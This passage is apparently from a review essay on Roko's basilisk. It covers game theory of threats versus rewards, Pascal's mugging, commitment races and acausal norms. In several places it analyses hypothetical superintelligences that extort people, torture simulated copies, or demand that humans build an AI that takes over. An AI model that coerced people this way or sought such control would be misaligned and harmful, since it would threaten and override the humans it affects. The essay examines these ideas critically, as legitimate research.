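The effect greatly reduces the resources a threatener must have, but not the amount it uses. The comparison in the previous example already counted only the punishments the AI carried out. An AI that controls the world would have enough resources to punish everyone, so the effect helps it little. It would matter much more for a weak threatener, which could frighten a large population with resources that would be enough for hardly any rewards.

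The dictator also depends on people being unable to act together. If they all refused, one person would die and the rest would be free. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest point out that governments use curfews to keep people from coordinating, and that a right to associate limits a government's power. The effect also disappears if the threatener divides the punishment equally among everyone whenever anyone disobeys, because the total punishment must then be at least as large as the total cost of obeying.

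Their model assumes that people choose independently, but agents that follow a logical decision theory might not. Suppose that everyone reasons alike and chooses a policy before learning their place in the queue. Obeying means a certain loss of 999 for each of them, while refusing carries a one-in-six-billion chance of losing 1,000. Refusing is the better policy, and an updateless agent would stick to it even at the front of the queue, whereas a CDT agent there would obey, as would all the CDT agents behind her. The targets of an acausal threat might therefore be able to coordinate on refusing even if they have no way to meet.

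A threatener can also threaten the same person with the same punishment more than once. In another of Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's examples, a criminal threatens to destroy a $100 painting unless its owner pays $90, then returns the next day with the same demand. The owner pays both times, spending $180 to keep a $100 painting. If he had foreseen the second demand, he would have done better to refuse the first and lose the painting.

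Repetition can make some threats work that would otherwise fail. Shavell and Spier (1996), in *Threats without Binding Commitment*, study a threatener who can't commit to carrying out his threat or to holding back. If carrying it out would leave him worse off, the victim pays him nothing. If it would benefit him and the number of demands is limited, the victim still has no reason to pay, because the threatener will act anyway. But if there is no final demand, continuing payments can keep him from acting, because he would lose future payments if he did.

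### When the threatener doesn't know its targets

An AI choosing a reward has to know how much each person wants. In Eaton and Engers's two-period model, one country tries to stop another from polluting. The first country knows how much damage the pollution does, but not whether the polluter gains a little from it (a "clean" target) or a lot (a "dirty" one).

Suppose that the damage is 10 in each period, and that polluting is worth 2 to a clean target and 6 to a dirty one. In the last period, an offer of 6 will stop either type. An offer of 2 stops only a clean one. If *θ* is the probability that the target is dirty, the higher offer is better when

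6 < 10*θ* + 2(1 − *θ*),

that is, when *θ* is above one half. In that case the victim pays 6 in both periods, and a clean target collects 12 for giving up something worth 4.

If dirty targets are less common, the victim may start with a lower offer. A clean target that accepts 2 in the first period reveals that it is clean and gets 2 again in the second, for a total of 4. If it instead rejects the offer and pollutes, it gains 2 in the first period, and if the victim then believes it is dirty and offers 6 in the second, it gets a total of 8. The promise of a reward therefore gives a clean target a reason to pollute.

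Threats produce bluffs too. A clean target may put up with a mild punishment once to convince the other country that punishing it is useless. If a harsher and more expensive punishment is also available, a dirty target may pretend to be clean so that it faces only the mild one. Eaton and Engers find that neither threats nor rewards are always better. In their model, the threatener also pays in advance for the ability to punish, as a country pays for an army, so it spends money even when the threat works.

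*Rewards versus Sanctions in International Relations* (Brekhov 2021) finds that with complete information, sanctions are always at least as good as rewards for the country using them. With incomplete information, rewards can be better if coercion would probably fail and the target wouldn't exploit the other side's generosity. Brekhov uses this to explain why the United States switched from punishments to inducements during the North Korean nuclear crisis of 1993–4.

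These results are weaker evidence than they seem against the view that superintelligences would prefer rewards. Superintelligences would presumably know a great deal about their targets, and in Eaton and Engers's model, a target that has no reason to bluff gives in whenever the punishment is worse than what it would lose by complying. But someone with a refusal policy would not give in, and the knowledge that lets an AI see through bluffs would also let it see that threatening her is pointless.

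The AI also might not know who is able to help. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest explain that the law rewards inventors and composers, rather than punishing everyone else for not inventing or composing, because the authorities can't tell who could have done it. Building a superintelligence is a similar task. If a million people have heard of the basilisk and only 100 can usefully help, rewarding those 100 would cost the AI 400 at the costs assumed earlier, while punishing all the others would cost it 999,900. It could save most of this by excusing people who were unable to help, but it would have to work out who they were, possibly long after their deaths. This is less of a problem in Roko's version, which demands money, because an AI could compare what people gave with what they earned.

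Mistakes weaken threats and promises equally. If the AI misjudges 10% of helpers and 10% of non-helpers, helping raises a person's chance of escaping punishment, or of getting a reward, by 80 percentage points instead of 100. But the mistakes have different consequences. If 95% of people help, about two-thirds of the people the AI punishes will be its supporters.

### When extortion is practical

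Baumann lists the conditions that make extortion feasible, starting with the payoffs. In his example, the threatener and the target each have $10,000. She demands $1,000 not to press a button that would destroy all of the target's money and cost her $500. Extortion works best when the threatener has a lot to gain compared with what she could lose, when the target has little to gain by refusing compared with what he could lose, and when the threat hurts him much more than it hurts her. Here she could gain twice what she could lose, and the button would hurt him 20 times as much as it would hurt her.

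If the target has a button of his own, the threat becomes much less attractive. Suppose he is certain to respond by destroying $2,000 of her money at a cost of $1,000 to himself. Carrying out the threat now costs her $2,500 in total, more than twice what she is demanding, and hurts him only 4.4 times as much as it hurts her.

Nobody could retaliate like this against an AI that ran the world. But before it exists, people can refuse to build it, and it would lose more from that than it could gain from any punishment. Roko's mob with pitchforks was a counterthreat of this kind, although it would work only if enough people joined.

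Once somebody has made a threat, the payoffs look like those of ordinary bargaining, because both sides would rather settle than see it carried out. According to Baumann, threats differ from trades mainly in how they affect behavior outside the deal. Giving in to extortion encourages others to extort the same person, so her total loss may be much larger than the demand, whereas accepting a good trade encourages others to offer her more of them. People therefore try to make future trades easier but prepare against threats in advance, for example by forming alliances or by holding knowledge instead of money.

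This is a better argument for rewards than the cost of punishing is. The worked example held the share of refusers fixed, but that share will rise if people respond to threats by learning to refuse them. A threatener that at first faced fewer than 36% refusers may then face more. Competition should have a similar effect. A person who receives several promises can choose the best one, but someone facing several extortionists may be unable to satisfy them all. Baumann tentatively expects this would make refusing everyone more attractive.

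The argument is weaker for an AI that needs people's help only once. Roko's AI would care only if its threats made people harder to extort before it came to power, but people have had plenty of time to prepare during the years of argument about the basilisk.

### Extortion by promised payments

Rewards can also be used to exploit people. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025), in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, describe an extortionist who never threatens to punish anyone. Their example starts with two players who have every reason to cooperate. (Row's payoff comes first.)

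| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

Without interference, Row and Column play Bottom and Right and get 10 each. Suppose an outsider demands 2 from Row. If Row refuses, the outsider will give Column 3 whenever Column plays Left. Column would then get 11 from Left when Row plays Bottom, compared with 10 from Right, so Column would switch and Row would get only 6. Row is better off paying the 2 and keeping 8. The outsider could have demanded anything up to 4, and doesn't have to pay Column anything because Row gives in.

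In a slightly different game, the outsider offers the payment to the victim. Row must hand over 2 or else receive 3 every time it plays Top. The payment would make Top worth playing, but Column would respond by playing Left, leaving Row with 7, including the payment. Row therefore does better by handing over the 2. Ramírez and colleagues calculate that the first scheme can work in 56.25% of all games with two players and two actions each, and the second in about 17%.

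The outsider's offer counts as a threat here because Row would fall below its baseline and the outsider would rather not spend the 3. As with other threats, the outsider pays only if Row refuses. An AI that could not hurt anyone could therefore still extort people by promising money to their rivals. Doing this acausally would be harder, since the victim would have to predict the rival's response as well as the AI's.

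The efficiency argument therefore depends on who would get the reward and for what. If the AI pays someone to do what it wants, she is at least as well off as before, but she is worse off if it offers to pay somebody else to do what she fears.

### Pascal's mugging and a limit on harm

The arithmetic so far relies on people being able to compare the cost of complying, *C*, with the harm they would suffer, *H*. The basilisk frightens people partly because the harm could be so large that this comparison seems pointless. Complying looks better whenever *p* × *H* > *C*, and for any probability *p* above zero, a large enough *H* satisfies this.

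Yudkowsky named the general problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, three years before Roko's post. A stranger asks for five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our world to kill a number of simulated people too large to write out in full with all the atoms in the universe. He is almost certainly lying, but with so many lives at stake, that doesn't seem to be enough reason to refuse. Promises can create the same problem. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, the mugger has forgotten his weapon and makes promises instead, eventually getting Pascal's wallet by offering him 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life.

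One proposed solution is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be. If nothing counts as worse than *M*, a person can ignore every threat whose probability is below *C* / *M*, whatever the threatener says it will do. In the case of acausal threats, an AI that could predict that no punishment would change the person's behaviour would have no reason to punish them. The limit therefore works like a refusal policy for sufficiently unlikely threats.

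The limit could be physical, because an AI with finite energy can cause only a finite amount of suffering. But she can't be certain about the physics, and a small chance of being wrong brings the problem back. The limit could also come from her values. If her utility function is bounded, each further year of torture counts for less than the one before, and the total never exceeds *M*.

Bounded values also have odd results. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that any theory of how to value gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, requiring people to give up 100 more years of happy life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a long enough happy life. It may be timid, permitting them to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or it may rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above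 C. Someone who limits how much harm can count is choosing timidity. Past a certain point, she would give up almost nothing to shorten a billion years of torture to a million.

#### How low the limit would have to be

The limit helps only if it is low enough for the probability in question. In the earlier example, giving everything away reduced a donor's wellbeing by 40 units, and torture reduced it by 100 units a year.

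| Worst harm that counts | Threats she can ignore |
|---|---|
| 200 years of torture | Less likely than 1 in 500 |
| 1,000 years | Less likely than 1 in 2,500 |
| 1 million years | Less likely than 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1 billion years | Less likely than 1 in 2.5 billion |

Roko's own estimate was about 1 in 500. Someone who agrees with him would need the limit to be at most 200 years of torture, which seems arbitrarily low. For someone who thinks the chance is one in a trillion, even a limit of a billion years is low enough. So the argument mainly reassures people who already think the basilisk is extremely unlikely.

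Another solution is to treat greater harms as less probable. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in 2007 that a stranger's claim about how many people will be hurt has very little to do with how many actually will be. This works well against a mugger, who can name any number he likes. In the basilisk, the target has to imagine the punishment herself because nobody names a number, so she has even less reason to think a larger figure is as likely to be right as a smaller one.

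#### Promises have a limit too

A limit on how good an outcome can be restricts promises in the same way. If no reward counts for more than *G*, she can ignore any promise whose probability is below *C* / *G*. The limit would favour promises only if *G* were larger than *M*, but most people would probably say that the worst torture is worse than the best life is good.

Rewards may also become expensive long before they reach the limit. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest point out that if money matters less to people as they get richer, losing $100 changes their wellbeing more than gaining $100 does. Repeated rewards can eventually stop working. For example, suppose that a target has $100, complying costs her $10, and her wellbeing rises with the logarithm of her wealth. The AI will carry out its threat or promise only with some probability.

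| Chance that the AI follows through | Fine needed | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $19 | $21 |
| 10% | $65 | $168 |
| 1% | Just under $100 | About $3.4 million |

In each row, the fine and the bonus change her wellbeing by the same amount, so a limit on wellbeing would rule out both at the same point. But the bonus costs far more to provide. The last row is extreme because, on a logarithmic scale, losing everything is infinitely bad. But acausal deals involve a lot of uncertainty, which makes the difference in cost larger.

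#### Whether suffering is cheaper than happiness

If the AI deals with simulated copies, a year of torture and a year of bliss might take about the same amount of computing. The computing needed for a threat or a promise then depends on how intense the torture or bliss can be. Suppose that torture is worth −100 a year and that the best possible life is worth 20 a year more than an ordinary one. To move a donor who thinks the chance is 1 in 500, the AI would need 200 years of torture or 1,000 years of bliss, so a reward would take five times as much computing as a punishment. If punishing someone still loses the AI 1 and compliance still gains it 10, threats would leave it better off than promises until about 45% of people refused.

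That applies to an AI that doesn't care about people. The efficiency argument is strongest against the AI Roko described, which is supposed to care about everyone and would therefore count the torture itself as a loss and the happiness as a gain. If it lost 100 units of value by punishing someone and 0.1 by rewarding someone, rewards would be better once more than about one person in 1,100 refused threats.

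Even that AI would struggle to find a suitable reward, because it was going to give everybody a world of plenty anyway, and extra luxuries might not mean much to people who already had everything they wanted. It could make the reward more valuable by giving plenty only to those who had helped, but everyone else would then be worse off than if it had made no promise, so the promise would have become a threat.

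## 2019 to 2026: who commits first, and whether norms can rule out threats

Refusing protects a target only if the threatener takes the refusal into account. A threatener could ignore whether its targets will refuse and commit to punishing all who do. The targets would then have to adapt to that commitment.

Derek Parfit described this contest in 1984. Two people share a desert island, and each can see the other's character perfectly. One makes himself into someone who always carries out his threats, then enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave can free himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, because the master won't make a threat that he knows will kill them both. But Parfit adds that the master has "foolishly" not threatened to ignore such a change. A more careful master would have announced that he would keep making his threats whatever the slave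 became.

### Throwing out the steering wheel

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes agents that each try to commit first so that the others must adapt. These agents choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who would probably give in, and cowards, because they give in to any credible threat unless doing so would damage their reputation too much.

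His main example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. The payoffs below follow an example by Mikhail Samin, who wrote about such games on LessWrong in 2024, except that the figure for both swerving is made up. (The first driver's payoff comes first.)

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
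| **First driver goes straight** | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

If the first driver visibly throws out her steering wheel, she can no longer swerve, so the second driver should swerve. If he does, she gets 5 and he gets −1. He could have won the same way by throwing out his own wheel before he saw what she had done, but if both drivers do this at once, they crash.

"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, which needn't match the order of events in time. An agent that knows about the other's commitment has to adapt to it, but by committing before it knows, it may get the other to adapt instead. In acausal bargaining, an agent might learn of a commitment just by thinking about the other side. Kokotajlo therefore expects constant pressure to commit before thinking much, even though everybody would do better if they all thought longer.

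Commitments meant as protection can also lead to conflict. In another of his examples, two AIs each commit to punishing bullies severely, but they define bullying slightly differently. When they meet years later, each mistakes the other's reasonable request for an attack, and they go to war.

Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't bind herself to do it, but an AI might be able to bind itself by altering its own code. In 2019 he wasn't certain that this was a big problem, but a year later he called it one of the most important things to be thinking about.

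### Giving in just often enough

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet someone who seems committed. His reply to Kokotajlo, which LessWrong's wiki page *Roko's basilisk* reprints, uses the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or leaves them both with nothing. Yudkowsky considers $5 each fair. If the proposer demands $6, Yudkowsky accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer gets slightly less on average than the $5 they would have got by proposing an even split. Committing to the demand earlier doesn't help, because the probability of acceptance depends only on the size of the demand.

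Samin worked through what this policy would mean for other offers:

| Offer | Proposer would keep | Chance of accepting (just under) | Responder's average | Average lost to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | Always accepts | $5 | $0 |
| $4 | $6 | 83% | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $3 | $7 | 71% | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $1 | $9 | 56% | $0.56 | $4.44 |

Rejecting every offer below $5 would also discourage unfair offers, but the responder would get nothing whenever she received one. By accepting most offers of $4, she gets most of that money on average and still gives the proposer no reason to make such offers.

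The same method works for threats in general. Let *V* be what the threatener gains if the target gives in, *k* what it loses if she doesn't, and *F* what it would get from a fair outcome. She gives in with a probability just below

(*F* + *k*) / (*V* + *k*).

In chicken, a fair outcome would be to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each driver on average. If one driver has thrown out his steering wheel, the other driver swerves with a probability just below (2 + 100) / (5 + 100), or about 97%, so that his average stays just below 2. Her own average is then −3.8, compared with −1 if she always swerved and −100 if she never did.

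In Samin's examples the target nearly always gives in, which makes the policy look mild. The target in chicken can give in so often because the other driver would lose 100 in a crash. In the model of Roko's argument, Bob gains $10,000 if Alice pays and loses only $1,000 by punishing her, and the fair outcome is that he gets nothing. She should therefore pay with a probability just below 1,000 / 11,000, or about 9%. If he has committed to punishing her anyway, she loses about $46,400 on average, instead of the $10,000 that paying would cost. If Bob lost only $1 by punishing her, she would pay about one time in 10,000. Against an AI that loses very little by punishing people, the randomised policy is therefore almost the same as always refusing.

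#### What the target has to know

The calculation also requires Alice to know what Bob stands to gain. Suppose her money is worth $100,000 to him, but she thinks it is worth $10,000 and pays 9% of the time. Threatening her then earns him about $8,200 on average. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse. A target with partial knowledge can give in rarely enough to be sure that the threat is unprofitable.

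Both sides also need similar ideas of fairness, which might come from a formal rule for dividing gains, such as the Shapley value or the ROSE value, or from intuition. If a proposer sincerely believes he deserves $6 and the responder thinks $5 is fair, one deal in six will still fail, although neither is trying to exploit the other. One commenter asked whether people should revise their idea of fairness after many rejections. Stubborn opponents can exploit people who revise it, but if nobody does, complicated deals could fail very often because there are so many ways to disagree about what is fair.

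Another commenter objected that the other player could punish Yudkowsky in proportion to how far his idea of fairness was from the player's own, which would give him a reason to change it. Yudkowsky answered that he would refuse to play a game in which the more sophisticated player gets $9, so an opponent who insisted on it would get nothing. The commenter replied that Yudkowsky would also lose the other $1.

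#### Stones and boulders

A threatener might try to make itself as unresponsive as an object. Samin imagines a stone with "Threat" written on it, and recommends treating its demand like anyone else's. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, objected that a driver obviously should swerve for a boulder that rolls into the road. But if people give way to boulders, threateners have a reason to appear just as unresponsive.

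Samin replied that it depends on why the boulder is there. Avoiding a boulder that fell by itself doesn't encourage more rockfalls, but if somebody sent the boulder because they expected drivers to swerve, swerving encourages them to send more. Another commenter thought that companies already do something similar when they send an unhappy customer to staff who have no authority to discuss terms.

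This seems right as long as the target can tell the two kinds of boulder apart. Wei Dai also asked whether anyone had a formal version of logical decision theory that implies Samin's answers. Another user recalled Yudkowsky saying about a year earlier that this was an open problem.

### The threatener can reason the same way

Researchers connected with the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs, doubt that better decision theory settles the matter. One of them replied to Samin in 2024 that targets and threateners face the same choice. Each wants a policy that doesn't depend on the other side, so that the other side will adapt to it. For the target that policy is refusal, and for the threatener it is punishment.

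Suppose Alice and Bob must each decide whether to commit before finding out what the other has done. If only Bob has committed, Alice finds out in time and pays.

| | Alice commits to refusing | Alice makes no commitment |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob commits to punishing** | Alice −$50,000, Bob −$1,000 | Alice −$10,000, Bob +$10,000 |
| **Bob makes no commitment** | Alice $0, Bob $0 | Alice $0, Bob $0 |

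If Bob knew that Alice had committed, he would leave her alone. Because he doesn't know, committing is a good gamble for him unless he is at least 91% sure that she has. Alice's commitment helps her only if it affects what he does, either because he can see it or because he correctly expects it.

The 2024 reply cited two earlier posts. The first, DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), discusses the advice to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He argues that this solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents follow the same advice or if the others adapt to whoever follows it. Counting on the others to adapt would be strange, since the person giving the advice refuses to adapt to them.

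Nearly all capable agents might follow the advice if they reasoned so similarly that one agent's choice determined the others'. DiGiovanni doubts that their reasoning is this similar. Two agents can accept the same decision theory but model a situation differently or hold different beliefs about strangers. Experience might not make them reason more alike either, because the best way to bargain depends on the opponent, and they may have faced different ones.

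Yudkowsky had said that he began work on timeless decision theory because he didn't believe two rational agents were doomed to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and he suggested being equally suspicious of commitment races. DiGiovanni replies that the two problems are different. Players in the prisoner's dilemma both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and need only a way to achieve it. In chicken, each driver wants the other to swerve, and becoming smarter doesn't obviously help them agree on who should.

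#### Two updateless agents

Updateless agents can wait until a threat arrives and then do whatever it would have been best to commit to beforehand, which seems to remove any reason to race. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent careless commitments. But if two updateless agents both ignore what they have learned about each other's demands, they are in effect choosing simultaneously. With the payoffs above, a driver should go straight if she thinks there is less than about a 4.8% chance that the other will too. Two drivers who are each 96% sure that the other will swerve will therefore both go straight and crash, even though each chose correctly given her beliefs.

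*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) describes a trade-off. An agent that lets its choice depend on what the other agent does can avoid conflict, but it also gives the other agent a way to control it. Learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use doesn't avoid the trade-off, because that decision would also depend on the facts. Soto quotes Abram Demski's description of two updateless agents meeting as "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

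Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, since it can respond to whatever it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but answered that the past self still has to decide which future actions should depend on which facts. Past selves with different beliefs will decide differently, and nothing guarantees that their decisions will be compatible.

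Superintelligences may not be clever enough to solve this problem. Soto thinks that getting smarter is enough for problems that stay equally hard as the agent improves, such as beating a human at Go. But smarter agents also find better ways to take advantage of each other, so bargaining may be more like trying to beat a copy of oneself at Go, which doesn't get any easier.

Neither author predicts endless war, and DiGiovanni expects smart agents mostly to avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. The objection is to the claim that decision theory guarantees this. It refutes the claim that no rational agent would ever commit to a threat, since a rational agent with wrong beliefs about its targets could do so, but it doesn't show that such beliefs are common.

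### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, argued that agents need not hurry, because they can think for as long as they like provided they commit before simulating each other. The post also proposed a way to limit the damage when two commitments clash. Each side demands a share of a pie. If the other side takes more than that demand leaves over, the first side destroys the excess, plus another half a per cent for every one per cent by which its own share falls short of its demand.

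If both sides demand 51%, each gets 47%, so a small disagreement wastes only 6% of the pie. The losses grow quickly, though. By the same rule, each side would get 20% if both demanded 60%, and nothing if both demanded two-thirds. The method depends on the two sides making similar guesses about what the other will accept.

Within a few days, the post's author found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could make an exception to its policy and give in to anyone who became as immovable as a rock without knowing about the exception. This wouldn't encourage anyone to become a rock, because the exception applies only to agents it couldn't have influenced. But if many agents reason like this, the ones who commit rashly will win after all.

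A commenter had argued that refusing a rock's demand punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. The author thought this might work even when the earlier decision-maker was too simple to simulate anybody, if it shared some simple piece of reasoning with the refusing agent. This brings back the question of how similar two minds must be for one's choice to determine the other's, and nobody has a precise answer.

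The disagreement continued in the comments on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), which proposed research on making conflicts between AIs less destructive. A commenter expected smart agents using logical decision theories to solve the problem without this research, and linked to Samin's post. DiGiovanni answered that it may well be irrational to threaten someone known to follow Samin's policy, but the threatener might have committed earlier, when it expected its target to follow a different policy.

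### What might favour the targets

The researcher who raised the symmetry objection against Samin also accepted that something might break the symmetry, such as cooperation among targets. The figures for Alice and Bob show how this could work. If Bob can't tell which targets have committed to refusing, he no longer gains by committing to punish once about 91% of them have, so the targets who haven't committed are protected too.

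Until enough people refuse, however, a refuser who meets a committed Bob loses $50,000 instead of $10,000, so nobody wants to go first. As with the dictator's single bullet, people who reason alike and follow a logical decision theory could all refuse together. But threateners might also support one another, since each punishment they carry out makes the next threat more believable.

Kokotajlo has since become more hopeful for a different reason. He thinks that few agents start out as the bullies and cowards in his post. People get angry, care about fairness and will accept losses to resist exploitation, because evolution and culture gave their ancestors these habits long before any particular bully came along. If most agents are like this, committing to exploit others mainly leads to destructive fights. DiGiovanni agreed that an agent would probably need fairly extreme values and little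 to lose to find such a commitment appealing, but he thought misaligned AIs might have such values.

These habits give targets an advantage that the table leaves out, because a threatener that knows about evolution would expect some people to refuse. But it would also expect many to give in. Kokotajlo remarked that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved. Kidnapping is still rare in most countries because governments suppress it, so preventing it doesn't depend on families refusing to pay.

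### A norm against inverting what others value

Yudkowsky has suggested a norm that might protect superintelligences from threats, as the police protect families. A utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent values them. A "utility-function inverter" works out what another agent would most hate and threatens to bring it about. Yudkowsky guessed that children in dath ilan, his fictional society, would learn to destroy all such inverters but never to invert the inverters' utility functions. He wouldn't want reality to fill up with inverters.

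He was writing about commitment races, and the wiki page *Roko's basilisk* applied the idea to Roko's AI. The label fits because the AI would choose torture for how much its targets would hate it. The norm allows ordinary hard bargaining, since a proposer who demands $6 and walks away if refused leaves the responder at the baseline.

The ban on inverting the inverters is meant to stop enforcers from becoming inverters themselves. The 2025 post on commitment races had proposed doing half as much harm to an aggressor as the aggressor had done. This would break Yudkowsky's rule if the defender chose the harm based on how much the aggressor would hate it.

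The norm of destroying inverters is closer to a warning than a threat by Schelling's test, because enforcers who expect an inverter to come after them next would want to destroy it anyway. The norm might still look like a threat because destroying inverters also pushes them below their baseline.

The norm still needs enforcers who can reach the offender. They cannot destroy an AI in a part of the universe that their signals will never reach, and they could not easily destroy one that already ruled the world. Enforcers would also have to agree on who was an inverter. Kokotajlo's two AIs each had a rule against bullying, but they went to war because they defined bullying differently.

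### Acausal normalcy

Andrew Critch had argued that agents could rely on short proofs about each other instead of simulations. In 2023 he proposed that norms could arise without any contact. Bargaining separately with every possible civilisation would require an enormous amount of modelling. Working out which rules most civilisations would accept, and following those, would require less. Critch calls this "acausal normalcy" and thinks moral philosophers have long been doing something roughly like it.

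Critch expects the rules to include respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means getting consent from whoever is on the other side before crossing it. Civilisations with completely different tastes could all arrive at this rule, because it is simple and doesn't depend on anyone's tastes. Torturing copies of people to influence the originals would presumably violate it. Critch believes that no powerful and dangerous idea about acausal trade survives clear reasoning, and says that focusing on the worst possible trades is a poor way to find good ones.

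A distant civilisation could enforce such a norm by refusing to trade with agents that use threats. In the earlier example, trade raised the cathedral agent's total from 10 to 14.1, so if its potential partners all refused, it would have to extort more than 4.1 to come out ahead. An embargo needs no weapons, but the partners must be able to predict who uses threats, and it has no effect on an agent that doesn't trade.

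Wei Dai asked why the agents would settle on norms when they could merge their goals into a single utility function. Critch replied that merging already requires rules about boundaries. For example, the agents would need a way to deal with an agent that had exaggerated its preferences to get a larger share. Wei Dai also suggested that most civilisations may lose control of their AIs, in which case most of the agents setting the norms would have goals that nobody intended. That would make it harder to guess which norms they would agree on.

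Critch's argument makes it plausible that many agents would favour some rule against threats, but it doesn't show whether a particular AI would follow that rule when it had more to gain by breaking it. He doesn't claim that the norms would be binding, and he strongly suspects that AIs wouldn't automatically discover and obey them. He points out that humans often treat each other badly despite having worked out similar rules.

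### Whether such norms would protect humans

One reader asked Critch why aliens would treat humans well when humans have so little to contribute. An embargo by humans would also be ineffective, since hardly anyone would miss their trade, so humans would have to rely on stronger agents to enforce the norm.

Those agents might have selfish reasons to do it. Each could worry about meeting a stronger agent, and a rule that protected only the strong would leave them arguing about how strong an agent had to be to qualify. A proposal discussed on LessWrong goes further and has agents keep the commitments they would have made before they knew who they were or what they valued.

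A critic replied that even this proposal might not protect weak agents. An agent that didn't know who it was would weigh a powerful agent's gains from making threats against a weak agent's losses, and some powerful agents might value their gains enormously. The agents would also have to set aside the same knowledge. If there were five equally natural ways to imagine not knowing who one was, each agent could race to commit to the one that suited it best.

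Kokotajlo compares the likely result to human government, where capable people rule over the rest but mostly settle for taxes and obedience to the law. Wei Dai thinks it could be much worse. Human rulers need their subjects alive to work and content enough not to rebel. A superintelligence could avoid both problems by demanding that its victims build an AI with its goals and let that AI take over, which is close to what the popular version of the basilisk demands. Wei Dai also considers humans bad at resisting threats, citing how many have given in to the threat of hell, and worries that AIs that learn from humans will be no better.

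For now, people are probably protected more by their inability to see an AI's commitments than by any norm. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that in a game of Chicken, a driver gains nothing by throwing out his steering wheel if the other driver is blindfolded and can't see him do it. Kokotajlo replied that the first driver can still see the blindfold and adapt to it. That doesn't help Roko's AI, however, because its donors had no way of detecting its commitment.

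People could lose this protection by building an AI that can study distant minds for them. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* opens with a story in which a friendly superintelligence simulates a hostile one out of curiosity. The simulated AI tells the people watching that others like it exist elsewhere and will torture anyone who doesn't make paperclips. The people check its code, find that it is sincere, and start making paperclips. According to the post, they should have committed to refusing such threats before running the simulation.

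## 2022 to 2026: bargaining rules and agent designs that blunt threats

Agents that agreed not to threaten each other would still need a way to divide what they gained by cooperating. Game theorists have proposed rules for this since 1950, and several of the best known give more to whoever can do the most damage. Since 2022, a few researchers have looked for rules that don't. Others have tried to design agents that lose less when they are threatened.

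### What happens if the talks fail

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, use the example of two hot-dog vendors. Every day each chooses between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. (The first vendor's profit comes first.)

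| | Second goes to the airport | Second goes to the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **First goes to the airport** | $120, $40 | $240, $200 |
| **First goes to the beach** | $600, $80 | $300, $100 |

Without a deal, both vendors go to the beach and make $300 and $100. They could make $680 between them if the second vendor went to the airport, but she would make $20 less there and will want to be paid for going.

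How much each vendor gets depends on the disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails. Here, the first vendor would get $300 and the second $100. A deal adds $280 to their combined total, and splitting that equally leaves the first vendor with $440 and the second with $240.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a general rule for choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point. When the players can pay each other, this rule splits the gains equally. Nash first took the disagreement point as given, but *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) let the players choose it. Each first declares what she will do if the talks fail, and they then bargain from the outcome those two plans would produce. A player can therefore choose a plan for its effect on the bargain, even if she would hate to carry it out.

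This brings back the problem of follow-through, because Nash's players need some way to enforce their threats. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that enforcement is much less of a problem when the players meet repeatedly and can sign contracts.

Kalai and Kalai show that when players can pay each other, Nash's solution and its main rivals all agree. They call the result the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. It has two ingredients. Let *s* be the largest total the players can reach together. Let *d* be the first player's lead over the second in an imaginary contest where each tries to do as well as possible relative to the other. The players then get

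(*s* + *d*) / 2 and (*s* − *d*) / 2.

For the vendors, *s* is 680 and *d* is 200, which gives $440 and $240 again. Neither vendor needs to be spiteful, because each would go to the beach anyway.

### A button that nobody presses

Now suppose that Alice and Bob each get 5 if neither does anything. This time Alice is the threatener, and she acquires a button that lowers her payoff by 1 and Bob's by 8 if she presses it.

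| | Alice | Bob | Alice's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She doesn't press it** | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **She presses it** | 4 | −3 | 7 |

The largest total is still 10, but *d* has risen from 0 to 7, so the CoCo value moves from 5 and 5 to 8.5 and 1.5. Equivalently, the disagreement point is now 4 and −3, and a deal adds 9 to the players' combined payoff, with each player getting half of that gain. Alice never presses the button because Bob pays her 3.5 not to, which leaves him well below his baseline.

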